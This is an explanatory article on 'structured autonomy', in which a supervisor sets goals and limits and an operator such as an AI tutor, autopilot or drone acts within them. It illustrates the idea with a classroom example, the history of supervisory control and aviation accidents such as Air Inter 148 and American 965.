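# Structured autonomy in human oversight of AI

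## What structured autonomy means

Structured autonomy divides control over a piece of work between a supervisor and an operator. The supervisor sets the goals, content and limits, and is responsible for the result. The operator controls the live interaction, which consists of the individual actions, messages or movements that make up the work. The operator may be a pilot, a pupil working with an AI tutor, or an AI agent, which is a program that pursues a task by acting on its own. A setting is anything the supervisor fixes for a stretch of work, such as a difficulty level. A limit is a setting that rules out some actions and lets the operator choose among the rest.

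Structured autonomy is a new term with no agreed definition, but the arrangement it describes is much older. Engineers have studied it since the 1960s as supervisory control, and people who build therapy robots call a similar arrangement supervised autonomy. It matters more now because an AI system can take more small actions in an hour than a person can review.

### A teacher with thirty pupils

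If an AI tutor sends 40 messages to each of 30 pupils during a 50-minute lesson, it sends 1,200 in total. A teacher who wanted to decide every message herself would have two and a half seconds for each, including the time to read what the pupil had just written.

The teacher can instead set four things for each pupil before the lesson: a goal (adding fractions with unlike denominators), a difficulty level, a set of exercises, and a limit (no full solution until the pupil has tried twice). For 30 pupils, that makes 120 settings, which take 20 minutes at ten seconds each, or less if many pupils share the same values. Her choices then affect every message, although she writes none of them herself.

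She has also given up some control, because changing the settings can't fix a message the tutor has already sent. Suppose the tutor's 17th message to one pupil explains a fraction badly. The teacher can intervene by explaining the fraction herself, which repairs that exchange and leaves the settings unchanged. Or she can lower the difficulty setting, which affects every message from the 18th on. She should intervene if the mistake is isolated and change the setting if it is part of a pattern, but she usually needs more than one message to tell which it is.

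### The arrangement in symbols

Let $s_t$ be the situation at step $t$ (the conversation so far, with the pupil's latest answer), $a_t$ the action the operator takes, and $\theta$ the settings. The operator follows a policy $\pi$, a rule that turns situations and settings into actions:

$$a_t \sim \pi(a \mid s_t, \theta)$$

The operator picks its action with probabilities that depend on the situation and on the settings $\theta$. The situation changes at every step, while the supervisor rarely changes $\theta$. In the classroom, $t$ runs from 1 to 40, $\theta$ has four components, and thirty copies of the formula run in parallel, each with its own $\theta$. Under live control the formula does not apply, because the supervisor picks $a_t$ directly.

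A limit defines a set of permitted actions, and the policy assigns zero probability to every action outside that set. The other settings change the probabilities of the permitted actions.

The notation also shows where structured autonomy ends. If $\theta$ is so detailed that only one action remains in every situation, the supervisor has made all the choices in advance and the operator is following a script. If $\pi$ is the same for every value of $\theta$, the supervisor has no control. Philosophers of technology call the link missing in this second case "tracking". A system tracks a person's reason if it would behave differently were the reason different. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) takes this condition from earlier work on meaningful human control. If a teacher moves the difficulty from 3 to 5 and gets the same questions, the tutor does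 not meet this condition.

### Other ways to divide control

| Arrangement | Who chooses the action | When the supervisor acts | The teacher's work in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live control | The supervisor | At every step | Writes 1,200 messages |
| Per-action approval | The operator proposes; the supervisor consents or refuses | At every step | Rules on 1,200 drafts |
| Shared control | Both, with their inputs blended | Throughout | Has a hand in 1,200 messages |
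| Structured autonomy | The operator, within the settings | Beforehand, and at occasional changes | Makes 120 settings |
| Full autonomy | The operator, which also chooses its own goals | Not after the start | Switches the tutor on |

Per-action approval is familiar from coding agents. In GitHub's *The harness is all you need (mostly)*, the agent stops and waits for consent each time it needs to do some work, unless the user turns on "Allow All". Approval takes less effort per decision than live control, but it requires just as many decisions, so the teacher still faces 1,200 of them. Baum and colleagues give the example of an AI secretary that handles dozens of letters and appointments an hour. If its owner reviews each item seriously, she is back to making individual decisions, and she no longer has a reason to use the secretary.

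*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and says humans cannot approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. The teacher might require the tutor to ask her before it moves a pupil to a new topic, and let it do everything else without asking. Structured autonomy can therefore include some approval, as long as the supervisor has specified in the settings beforehand when it is required.

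Shared control instead combines the two parties' inputs in a weighted average, $a_t = \lambda u_t + (1-\lambda) v_t$, where $a_t$ is the action, $u_t$ the supervisor's input, $v_t$ the operator's, and $\lambda$ a weight between 0 and 1. This suits a steering angle or the force of a robot arm, where the average of two inputs is also a sensible input. Sentences cannot be averaged, so the scheme has no exact counterpart in the classroom. Engineers distinguish sharing control from trading it, where one party hands the whole task to the other for a while, as when the teacher takes over a pupil's conversation for two minutes.

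*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) defines decision autonomy, at the far end of the range, as a system's ability to carry out decisions without human oversight. A fully autonomous tutor would choose $\theta$ as well as $a_t$, and so decide for itself what the pupil should learn. Full autonomy is hard to find because someone always chose the program and its purpose.

### Supervisory control

The engineering version of structured autonomy began with the problem of controlling distant machines over a delayed signal. By 1965, laboratory experiments had shown that people steer a remote arm or vehicle badly when the signal is delayed, and the same problem soon appeared on a real mission with the lunar lander Surveyor. If the controls also let the operator feel the forces on the machine, a delay in that feedback can make the whole system unstable. People cope by moving a little and waiting to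 see what happened. In 1967 William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a way to avoid the problem, which Sheridan later described for space robots in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*. The human sends goals, constraints and plans, and a computer at the far end does the fast sensing and moving. The delay then affects the instructions but not the movements. The method also helped where there was no delay but a person's reactions were too slow to avoid a collision or a dropped object.

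Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, applied the idea to underwater vehicles and their manipulators. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop of nine experts, gives the fullest early definition. In the strict sense, supervisory control means that a human sets the initial conditions for a computer, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through its own sensors and effectors. The broader sense requires only that a computer turn the human's commands into detailed actions, even without feedback to correct them. The AI tutor meets the strict definition because it reads each answer before it replies, while a program that plays a fixed set of slides on command would meet only the broad one.

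A thermostat is a simple example of a closed loop. A resident sets it to 20 °C, and the device repeatedly measures the room's temperature, switching the heating on at 19.5 and off at 20.5. The resident adds a slower loop around this one by turning the dial when they feel cold, and the household adds a still slower loop around both by changing its habits when the heating bill arrives. Chemical plants and power stations nest loops in the same way. According to the textbook chapter *Supervisory Control*, a supervising computer supplies target values, or setpoints, to controllers that run the continuous loops, whereas under manual control a person works the valve. IEEE's *Supervisory Control* traces this separation to the mid-twentieth century, when plants grew too complex to run by hand from a panel.

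Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into five functions, now usually listed as plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn (Sheridan and Hennessy call the second "instruct"). Planning means deciding what the machine should do by itself and when it should stop, as the teacher does when she picks fractions as the goal. Teaching means putting the plan into the machine, which she does by entering the settings. Monitoring means watching the machine and making small adjustments to its setpoints while it runs. Intervening means breaking into the loop to switch tasks or to act by hand in an emergency. The simplest case in the report is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the door. Learning means using the experience to plan better next time.

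These functions form loops of different lengths, as with the thermostat. The loop between monitoring and adjusting repeats quickly. Intervening leads back to new instructions after a longer delay, and learning leads back to planning after the longest delay. One supervisor can run many such systems at once, as the teacher does with thirty tutors. The report calls this arrangement "fanning out".

Writers on AI agents have adopted the scheme with little change. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Baum and colleagues, 2026) uses the five functions to study how programmers supervise coding agents. It places planning and teaching before the agent acts, monitoring and intervening while it acts, and learning afterwards. Baum and colleagues argue that as automation increases, the emphasis shifts from monitoring and intervening to the other functions, because close monitoring uses up the time that automation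 saves and is the function people find hardest to keep up.

Sheridan's term rests on an analogy with a manager of people, who gives general directives that staff understand and turn into detailed work. The analogy is weak because a manager can ask a subordinate whether he sees why something matters, and correct him if he doesn't. Baum and colleagues doubt that conversation reliably corrects an AI agent in this way, and conclude that the supervisor must state explicitly what a human colleague would pick up on the job. The thermostat comparison also fails, because nobody can write down the policy of a tutor built on a language model in one line and work out what a new setting will do, as anyone can for a thermostat. The teacher has to try a setting to learn its effect.

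### A loose term

No paper in AI or engineering seems to define "structured autonomy". The clearest documented use is as the name of a product, *Structured Autonomy*, which Burke Holland, who works at GitHub, published in December 2025. It is a set of prompts, specific to the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, that separates planning from implementation. Awesome Copilot's *Structured Autonomy Plugin* distributes it under the motto "Premium planning, thrifty implementation". *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) uses the words once, in saying that "structured autonomy taxonomies" can help to define the human's role, though "structured" may well describe the taxonomies. The same paper expresses the idea without using the name when it says that routine work should proceed without human involvement while it stays within declared limits.

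One research paper defines the phrase in the context of training doctors. In *Residents' Experiences with Personalized Learning in Postgraduate Training*, de Heer, Hart and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 Dutch trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, whose programme combined fixed outcomes with development tracks that had no set outcomes and no assessment. They use "structured autonomy" to mean a balance between enough curricular structure to legitimise the trainees' work on these tracks and enough openness to let them direct it. Some trainees found the openness too vague and wanted examples. The programme fixed broad topics and the trainees chose their own learning goals, whereas in the classroom example the teacher chooses the goals.

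Education researchers also use "autonomy" in a different sense. *Why Controlling Teaching Persists in Medical Education* treats it as a learner's sense of volition and ownership, which is compatible with close guidance. It compares good teaching to a jungle gym, where learners move freely within clear boundaries. An engineer who calls a machine autonomous means that it acts without a person's help and makes no claim about how the machine feels. Evidence that structure and autonomy work well together for pupils or junior doctors therefore does not apply to AI agents without further argument.

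Nearly the same arrangement has other names. Baum and colleagues list "human-over-the-loop" and "anticipatory human-on-the-loop" for people who set constraints before a system runs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found programmers setting constraints in advance and called this "a priori control".

### Operator, control and oversight

The word "operator" causes the most confusion. Sheridan and Hennessy use it for the human who supervises the computer. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks five roles for the user of an agent, in order of increasing agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Its operator is therefore directly involved in the work. AI companies also use the word for a business that deploys their model. The teacher would be an operator in Sheridan and Hennessy's sense, and her school might be one in the AI companies'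 sense. Under the definition at the start of this section, the operator is whoever acts from moment to moment.

"Control" and "oversight" also need careful definition. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for operational measures that people take to prevent failures, before or during a system's work. They use "oversight" for what happens after the fact or at the level of policy, and "supervision" for both. By these definitions, the teacher exercises control through her 120 settings and by stepping in at message 17, while reading the transcripts in the evening is oversight, as is the school's decision about which tutors to allow. Manheim and Homewood also count a system prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives before a conversation, as control exercised in advance.

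Baum and colleagues call the same advance rule-setting "anticipatory oversight", so two recent papers use opposite labels for the same act. The disagreement matters in practice because Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires "human oversight" of high-risk systems, and a company could read that as a duty to set limits, to watch, or to audit. Manheim and Homewood add that oversight meant to prevent harm ultimately depends on control. For example, if the teacher finds a bad pattern in the evening's transcripts, she still has to change a setting to prevent harm.

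## How aviation separates setting goals from flying

A pilot can turn an airliner left by moving the control stick, dialing a new heading into the autopilot, or changing the route in the flight management system, the computer that stores the flight plan and works out how to follow it. The aircraft may end up on the same heading each time, but the pilot makes fewer of the decisions with the autopilot than with the stick, and fewer still with the flight management system. Crews have moved between these three layers of control since the 1980s, and accident investigators have documented in detail what happens when an instruction at one of them is wrong.

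### From the stick to the route

On most older jets, the control column moves the surfaces on the wings and tail through cables and hydraulics. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, puts computers between the pilot's sidestick and those surfaces. When the pilot pushes the sidestick left, she requests a rate of roll, and the computers calculate how far to move each surface to produce it. She still chooses every turn and climb as it happens, so hand flying remains live control even when computers move the surfaces.

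With the autopilot on, the crew sets targets and the autopilot flies the aircraft to meet them. *Airbus A320-111*, from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes a 1992 accident involving an A320. A few minutes before the accident, a controller told the captain to turn to a heading of 090 degrees (due east). The captain used the autopilot's heading mode, and the autopilot chose how steeply to bank and when to level the wings. For a descent, the crew enters an altitude and a descent rate, and the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold that rate.

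The crew enters a route into the flight management system as a list of waypoints (radio beacons or named points on the map), often with altitudes and speeds. The system works out the track between waypoints and where to begin the descent, and it passes targets to the autopilot, so the crew no longer chooses headings.

| Layer | What the crew decides | What the machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Stick (on an A320) | Each turn, climb and descent, as it happens | How far to move each control surface |
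| Autopilot | Heading, altitude, speed, descent rate or angle | The bank, nose attitude and thrust that will hold them |
| Flight management system | The order of waypoints, with any altitude and speed restrictions | The headings between waypoints and the point where descent begins |

These layers run at very different speeds. Boy (2020), in *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years*, takes four loops described by the pilot Etienne Tarnowski and gives each a time constant, which is roughly its response time. An autopilot that holds a single value, such as speed, responds in about half a second. Guidance that handles several values together takes about 15 seconds, and navigation takes about a minute. Air traffic management, which connects the aircraft to people on the ground, takes about ten minutes. A mistake in an outer loop therefore takes longer to show, and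 the aircraft can travel a long way before anyone notices it.

The Boeing 247 flew with an autopilot in 1933, but it was automating the outer loops that changed who sat in the cockpit. Transoceanic flights had a crew of five until the 1950s and have two today, because airlines removed the radio operator, the navigator and then the flight engineer as equipment took over their tasks. Boy argues that around the time of the A320 the pilot's job changed from controlling the aircraft's path to managing the systems that control it, and that few people noticed at first. He adds that everything went right once the industry understood this, which is hard to accept given the accidents of the 1990s.

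### Limits on what the pilot can do

The flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft flies safely. On aircraft with electronic controls, the manufacturer can program the computers to stop the pilot from flying outside it. The manufacturer acts as a supervisor who set the limits years before the flight, and the pilot as an operator who chooses freely within them.

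Take the load factor, which measures how hard the wings are lifting in multiples of the aircraft's weight. In normal operation with its flaps in, an A320 allows values between −1 and 2.5. If the pilot's stick position requests $u$, the computers deliver

$$a = \min(\max(u, -1),\ 2.5)$$

The flight computers deliver a 2 g maneuver when the pilot requests one, but limit a 3 g request to 2.5 g. They also cap the bank angle at 67 degrees and keep the wing's angle to the airflow below the point at which it would stall. The pilot cannot override these limits while the system is working normally, though some of them disappear after certain failures.

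Boeing chose differently for its 777. If the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back towards a shallower bank, and if she lets go, the aircraft returns to one by itself. Or she can push harder and keep the steep bank. In the formula above, Boeing's limit makes extreme values of $a$ harder to request but never changes $a$, so the pilot feels the limit and decides whether to respect it.

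The argument for the Airbus design is that it helps in emergencies that leave no time for careful flying. A pilot who must climb over a ridge can pull the stick all the way back and keep it there, and the computers will hold the steepest safe angle more steadily than she could by feel. After an A320 lost thrust in both engines over New York in 2009 and came down on the Hudson River, US investigators concluded that this protection let the captain pull fully back without risk of a stall. They also found that the software had reduced the effect of his last pull before the aircraft hit the water, so the nose came up less than he commanded.

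Boeing's defenders answer that nobody can foresee every emergency. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet above the Pacific. The crew recovered at around 5 g, twice the A320's hard limit of 2.5 g, and landed the damaged aircraft with everyone alive. The A320's limit might have prevented that recovery. The example is weakened, however, by the possibility that a limit on bank angle would have stopped the roll that began the fall.

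Faulty information is a more serious problem for hard limits. In 2014 two sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze during the climb and gave a false reading of the wing's angle to the airflow. The computers lowered the nose to prevent a stall that was not happening, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute while the pilot pulled back on the stick. The crew recovered full control by switching off air data units, which took the computers out of their normal mode. So even the Airbus limit had an override, but it was indirect, and the crew had to work it out with help from the ground. Accident totals can't settle the argument between the two companies, because their aircraft also differ in age, routes and crew training.

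### Dispatcher, controller and captain

Airlines divide the same work among people. In the United States, the captain plans a flight with a dispatcher, who works for the airline on the ground. They exercise what regulators call operational control, and the airline as a whole is responsible for it. Angle of Attack's *operational control* quotes the federal definition of the term as authority over "initiating, conducting or terminating a flight".

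*Flight Operations*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), makes the dispatcher and captain jointly responsible for preflight planning, delay and dispatch release, the authorisation for a flight to leave. The dispatcher then follows the flight's progress and gives the crew information they need for safety. If either the dispatcher or the captain thinks the flight cannot continue safely as planned, the dispatcher must cancel it or release it on a new plan, so going ahead with the original plan requires both to agree. On international services, the dispatcher issues "instructions" as well as information, a word the domestic rule leaves out.

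During the flight the captain commands the aircraft. The general rule, in the eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, gives the captain direct responsibility for the aircraft's operation and final authority over it, and allows the captain to depart from the rules in an emergency that requires immediate action. A more specific rule for airline flights does the same. A lawyer's letter from the FAA (2010) explains how that rule applies when the dispatcher and captain disagree. The dispatcher must tell the captain about any emergency he learns of, find out what the captain decides and record the decision. He may not declare an emergency against the captain's judgement, and he may act alone only when he cannot reach the captain.

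However, a captain who is legally free to ignore a suggestion from the person who plans the flights can still feel strong pressure to follow it. *AC 120 101 CHG 1*, an FAA advisory circular on dispatch, reports that US accident investigators recommended that the FAA tell airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule. The recommendation came from their report on Alaska Airlines 261, which crashed in 2000 after the crew had discussed a control problem with the company by radio.

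Controllers are a different kind of supervisor, because they work for the traffic as a whole. The federal definition on govinfo describes a clearance as authorisation for an aircraft to proceed under specified traffic conditions, to prevent collisions between known aircraft. A clearance might fix an altitude and a route, but the crew decides how to fly them. According to the eCFR's *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, a captain who has accepted a clearance may depart from it only with an amended clearance, in an emergency, or to follow an advisory from the collision-avoidance system, and must tell the controller as soon as possible. A pilot flying by sight in good weather may also cancel an instrument flight plan in most airspace. A captain who is unsure what a clearance means must ask at once.

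FAA's *Notification to Air Traffic Control (ATC) of Deviations From ATC Clearances* (1995) put the exception for collision warnings, which had been policy, into law. The collision-avoidance system, TCAS, detects nearby aircraft and instructs a crew to climb or descend. Boy describes this as a shift of authority from the ground to the aircraft and from people to a machine. In 2002 two airliners were converging over Überlingen, Germany. The controller told one crew to descend while TCAS told them to climb, and they followed the controller. The other crew followed TCAS, which told them to descend, and the collision killed 71 people. The aircraft would probably have avoided each other if both crews had given priority to the same source, whether the controller or TCAS. Because two supervisors were setting the same value, the crews needed to know in advance which one to follow, and the international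 guidance at the time did not make that clear enough.

In an emergency, a captain may break almost any federal flight rule, but the Airbus limits still prevent her from banking an A320 to 70 degrees. Regulators can rely on her to judge when a rule should give way, whereas the limits' designers wanted to guard against her judgement in a panic.

### Air Inter 148: a descent angle and a descent rate

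On the evening of 20 January 1992 an Air Inter A320 was approaching Strasbourg with 96 people on board. The crew had planned to approach from the other end of the runway, but accepted a different approach when the controller warned of a delay. The captain briefed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was on, and a controller was guiding the aircraft by radar towards the final approach.

The A320's autopilot panel had two modes for commanding a descent, one in which the crew set an angle and one in which they set a vertical speed. Both modes used the same knob and display window, and a button switched between them. The FAA explains that an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". A small label nearby showed the active mode.

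The aircraft began its descent at the right place but went down at 3,300 feet per minute instead of the roughly 800 the approach called for. It struck a mountain about 45 seconds later, and 87 people died. In *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993), the French Commission of Investigation could not establish the reason for the descent rate with certainty. The Commission thought it "quite probable" that the crew had confused the modes, failed to complete the switch between them, or set the wrong value, and it thought a fault in the panel very improbable. The familiar account, in which a pilot dialled 33 in the wrong mode, is therefore the most likely explanation but remains unproven.

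The size of the error follows from a little trigonometry. An aircraft with ground speed $v$ that descends at an angle $\gamma$ loses height at the rate

$$r = v \tan \gamma$$

With $\gamma = 3.3°$ and $r = 800$ feet per minute, $v$ is about 137 knots. At that speed, a descent of 3,300 feet per minute has an angle of about 13 degrees. The aircraft took 26 seconds to cover each nautical mile, and in that time it lost more than 1,400 feet instead of the intended 350 or so. Checking height against distance after one mile would have shown that the aircraft was over 1,000 feet too low, with perhaps 20 seconds left to act.

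The approach procedure required such checks, but the crew did not make them. The Commission of Investigation found that late radar guidance had suddenly increased their workload. Both pilots concentrated on lining up with the runway and left the vertical path entirely to the autopilot. They had also skipped many of the spoken call-outs in their manual. About 30 seconds into the descent, the captain said they needed to watch it, but neither pilot corrected the descent.

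The Commission found problems with the cockpit design as well as the crew's actions. It judged the display good enough for normal flying but unable to alert a crew to a setting error, and it thought the design of the vertical controls made some errors more likely under sudden workload. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system, an alarm for approaching terrain. Air Inter had tried early versions in the 1970s and decided against them because of false alarms. By the time of the accident, about 95 per cent of the world's aircraft covered by international standards had one.

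The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (1993) records that within weeks the French authorities warned airlines about confusing the two modes. Airbus later changed the display to show a vertical speed of that size as "-3300", so the crew can see the mistake when they read the number, without extra vigilance.

### American 965: a waypoint near the wrong city

A one-letter setting misled the crew of American Airlines 965. On 20 December 1995 their Boeing 757 was descending at night towards Cali, Colombia, in a valley with mountains on both sides. They were about two hours late, and the airport had no working radar. The planned route led past the Tulua and Rozo beacons, then over the airport and back to land from the south.

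The controller cleared the flight to Cali, and the captain entered a direct course there. According to the FAA's *Boeing 757-223*, the flight management system then removed the intermediate waypoints, including Tulua and Rozo, from the map display. Two minutes later the controller offered a straight-in landing from the north. The crew accepted, which saved time but meant they had to lose height much sooner and prepare a new approach while descending.

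They now wanted to fly to Rozo, which their paper chart marked with the letter R. One of them typed "R" into the computer, and it listed 12 waypoints in order of distance. Rozo was not on the list, because the database stored it under its full name. The nearest entry was Romeo, a beacon about 150 miles away, near Bogotá. A pilot selected it and executed the change, apparently without the other pilot's agreement, which company rules required. The autopilot turned the aircraft about 90 degrees left, towards the mountains.

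The turn went on for about a minute before the crew noticed. They then switched the autopilot from following the route to following a heading, which moved them one layer down and let them set the direction directly. They turned right, back towards the line of the runway, but they kept descending, and the turn took them over high ground. The terrain alarm sounded 13 seconds before impact. The pilots added full power and pulled up, but they did not retract the speedbrakes, the wing panels they had raised to descend faster. The aircraft hit a mountain at 8,900 feet, and only four of the 163 people on board survived. Investigators could not determine whether retracting the speedbrakes would have let the aircraft clear the ridge.

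Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, put most of the blame on the crew. Its *Findings* includes among the probable causes poor planning of the approach, inadequate use of automation, and failure to abandon the approach despite many cues. The authority also blamed the crew for not going back to basic radio navigation once the computer had become confusing. It listed as contributing factors the removal of waypoints and the mismatch between the charts and the navigation database, although the same company had supplied both the charts and the database.

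That allocation seems to put a little too much blame on the pilots and too little on the database. Still, the finding about radio navigation matters for anyone designing such a system. A supervisor who has lost track of what a setting is doing needs to drop to a layer of control she understands for everything the setting affects. The crew took back control of the plane's direction but let the descent continue, even though the safe altitude for the approach depended on the plane being in the valley.

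In both accidents the autopilot accurately carried out its instruction, but the instruction did not match what the crew intended. Both autopilots would have passed the previous test for structured autonomy, which was whether behaviour changes when the settings change. A supervisor therefore has to check the effect of a setting as well as its value. The Strasbourg crew needed to compare height with distance, and the Cali crew needed to look at where the new course led before executing it.

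### Mode error and automation surprise

Air Inter 148 is the standard illustration of a mode error, an instruction that suits one state of the machine but reaches it in another. The notation from the classroom example needs one more term to describe it. If $m$ is the active mode, then

$$a_t \sim \pi(a \mid s_t, \theta, m)$$

When $\theta = 33$, the aircraft descends at 3.3 degrees if $m$ is set to angle and at 3,300 feet per minute if $m$ is set to vertical speed. A supervisor who remembers the value $\theta$ but forgets the mode $m$ does not know which descent she has requested. The error on American 965 was different because the name "R" had two meanings regardless of the mode.

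The mode can also change without anyone touching a button. As an aircraft climbing to 10,000 feet nears that altitude, the autopilot will switch to a mode that levels it off, and then to one that holds the altitude. A change the crew did not expect can cause an automation surprise, in which the aircraft does something they cannot immediately explain. Over half of the Boeing 757 pilots in a 1989 NASA survey by the psychologist Earl Wiener agreed that the automation still surprised them.

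Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who study how people work with automated systems, tested this directly in an experiment published in 1994. Twenty experienced airline pilots flew a simulated trip in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. The researchers included tasks and events to reveal what the pilots knew about the flight management system and whether they could keep track of it. The pilots handled routine work well. Most of their difficulties came from losing track of the active mode or not fully understanding how the modes fitted together. These problems appeared mainly in unusual, hurried situations such as an aborted take-off.

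Sarter and Woods then studied the A320, whose automation could do more without instructions. They surveyed 167 of its pilots for a 1997 paper and had 18 fly a full simulated flight for a 2000 paper. Mode errors and surprises persisted, but there were now more situations in which pilots could step in late, or not at all, when the automation did something unwanted. On a simpler aircraft, an error usually begins with something the pilot did, which gives the pilot a reason to check the result. On the A320, the automation might act on a setting from several minutes earlier, or on a limit the pilot had not thought about.

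These samples are small and the scenarios were meant to provoke trouble, so the results cannot show how often mode errors occur on ordinary flights. But they make it hard to attribute the accidents to unusually careless crews. Labels alone are also not enough to prevent these errors. The A320 displayed the active mode, as European certification rules already required, but two people under pressure read the number and not the label beside it.

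### One commander and several aircraft

Drones take this division further, because the supervisor is not on board and may oversee several aircraft. The eCFR's *In-flight emergency* extends the captain's emergency power to the remote pilot of a small drone, who may depart from the drone rules as far as an emergency requires. But drones change how much the pilot can know about each aircraft.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, developed software for missions in which the radio link fails. The software, from its programme Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), let one mission commander direct a group of unmanned aircraft. In tests in Arizona in 2018, a commander gave objectives to up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft. The aircraft then divided the target searches and simulated attacks among themselves, including attacks on targets that appeared during the mission. When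 the testers cut communications, the aircraft carried on with the commander's plan.

Ferrell and Sheridan had proposed supervisory control for machines operated over a delayed signal. CODE dealt with losing the signal entirely, which makes the first instructions more important. A commander who loses the link can't correct a bad objective or call off an attack, so the limits she set beforehand are the only control she has left. DARPA's test showed that the aircraft could continue without contact, but the commander has to decide before take-off whether they should. She can, for instance, tell them to return if they lose the link.

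Newer aircraft use the same approach in flight. In October 2025 the US defence company Anduril first flew its YFQ-44A, a jet drone meant to accompany crewed fighters. The company said the aircraft followed a mission plan, adjusted its own controls, and returned to land at the push of a button, with nobody flying it by stick and throttle from the ground. This account comes from the manufacturer and covers only one aircraft, so it doesn't show how many such drones a fighter pilot could direct while flying her own aircraft.

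Researchers estimate the number with a measure called fan-out. In its simplest form,

$$N \approx \frac{AT}{IT}$$

where $AT$ is the time a drone stays usefully active on one round of instructions and $IT$ is the time the supervisor spends giving them. If a drone works for five minutes and each round takes 30 seconds, one person can keep ten busy. The estimate assumes that the drones take turns. If three need help in the same half-minute, two of them wait.

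In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested how many drones one pilot can supervise. Six experienced drone pilots each wore a headset showing a miniature three-dimensional model of a building site and supervised simulated drones inspecting the buildings. They could let a drone follow its automatic inspection, edit its route, or fly it by hand. These options are close equivalents of the layers in an airliner. The researchers increased the fleet to as many as 15 drones and measured what the pilots knew about the mission and its hazards. The pilots managed five to ten drones effectively. With more than ten, their workload rose and they reacted to alerts instead of following the fleet as a whole.

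A simulator study of six people is too small to establish a general number, and its buildings were stationary and mapped in advance. The change in how the pilots worked is more informative than the number. Someone who waits for alerts will catch only the problems the designers built alerts for, and neither of the wrong settings at Strasbourg and Cali triggered an alert when the crew entered it.

Xu and colleagues also designed their display to prevent mode error. When a pilot takes over a drone, the drone turns yellow on both maps and the status board changes to "Manual". The pilot can fly only one drone by hand at a time, while the others continue, hold position or return home. An early version of the display automatically zoomed in on the selected drone and followed it. That made taking over faster, but pilots lost sight of the rest of the fleet, so the researchers replaced it with a gentler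 movement. Lining up with the runway similarly drew the Air Inter crew's attention away from their descent.

Larger numbers are possible in simulation if software does more of the coordination. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a system from their own company, MSBAI, that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. A person sets the intent and constraints, approves consequential actions and can override the system. Learned models propose actions, and separate fixed rules can veto any that would break a hard limit. The veto resembles Airbus's envelope protection, except that it limits a machine's choices rather than a pilot's, and a person has authority over it. Because software coordinates the aircraft, the figure of 200 doesn't measure how many a person could follow.

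The FAA has been more cautious with its own controllers. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, it first used artificial intelligence in September 2026, in an airspace management system that adds to the existing traffic systems and leaves controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

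## Choosing which decisions the supervisor keeps

Manufacturers and regulators had mostly settled how to divide the work in these cockpits before the crews took off. A teacher who sets up an AI tutor, or an officer who directs a team of robots, has to settle much of this herself. For each decision, she can ask how much time there is to make it, who has the relevant information, whether anyone can undo the result, and how far the operator's aims differ from her own.

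### Time, information and reversibility

Time limits alone can determine who makes a decision. If a decision is due within two seconds and the supervisor needs ten to read the situation and answer, the operator will have to make it, even if the supervisor's judgement is better. The teacher with 1,200 messages is in this position.

A supervisor who is too slow to decide during the work can sometimes decide in advance for a whole class of situations, as Airbus did with its flight limits. This is the main way for a slow supervisor to keep a decision that is both urgent and dangerous. It only works if someone has foreseen the situation, and nobody had properly foreseen the frozen sensors on the Lufthansa A321.

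A supervisor usually has different information from those doing the work. *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) describes a remote supervisor who works through several "local actors", who see a narrow part of the situation continuously and in detail. The supervisor sees little of that detail but can follow progress towards the overall goal. In the classroom, the tutor has just seen a pupil add the denominators, while the teacher knows that the class has a test on Friday and that this pupil was ill last week. It therefore makes sense for the tutor to choose the next hint and for the teacher to choose the topic.

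The operator could instead report what it sees and let the supervisor decide. Shattuck and Woods point out that reporting is hardest when it matters most, because an unexpected event leads the supervisor to ask for reports just when the local actors are busiest. They add that supervisors who try to do the local actors' job soon lose sight of the larger goals.

Supervisors can also misjudge who knows more. *AI, Take the Wheel* describes 24 matches of a question-answering game in which 23 expert players could choose when and how to work with 16 AI agents. The mixed teams beat both the people and the agents working alone, but players rejected some correct suggestions and accepted some wrong ones. When a player and an agent disagreed, the agent's stated confidence was near chance at predicting whether the agent was right, so players could not rely on it when they most needed guidance.

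The harder a decision is to reverse, the more of the supervisor's time it deserves. The tutor can repair a clumsy explanation in its next message. Moving to an easier course may set a pupil back a term, and nobody can unsend a report to parents. The teacher should keep the decisions about course changes and reports even though she could delegate them, since they come up rarely and she has time to think.

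The psychologist Raja Parasuraman and two US Army researchers applied similar reasoning to military systems in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007). They recommend automating the collection and analysis of information to a very high level if necessary, but only moderately automating decisions that put lives at risk, with a human making the final choice. They cite THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles, as a system that automates these stages to different degrees. It automates much of the sensing, analysis and selection but leaves a person in control of carrying out the action.

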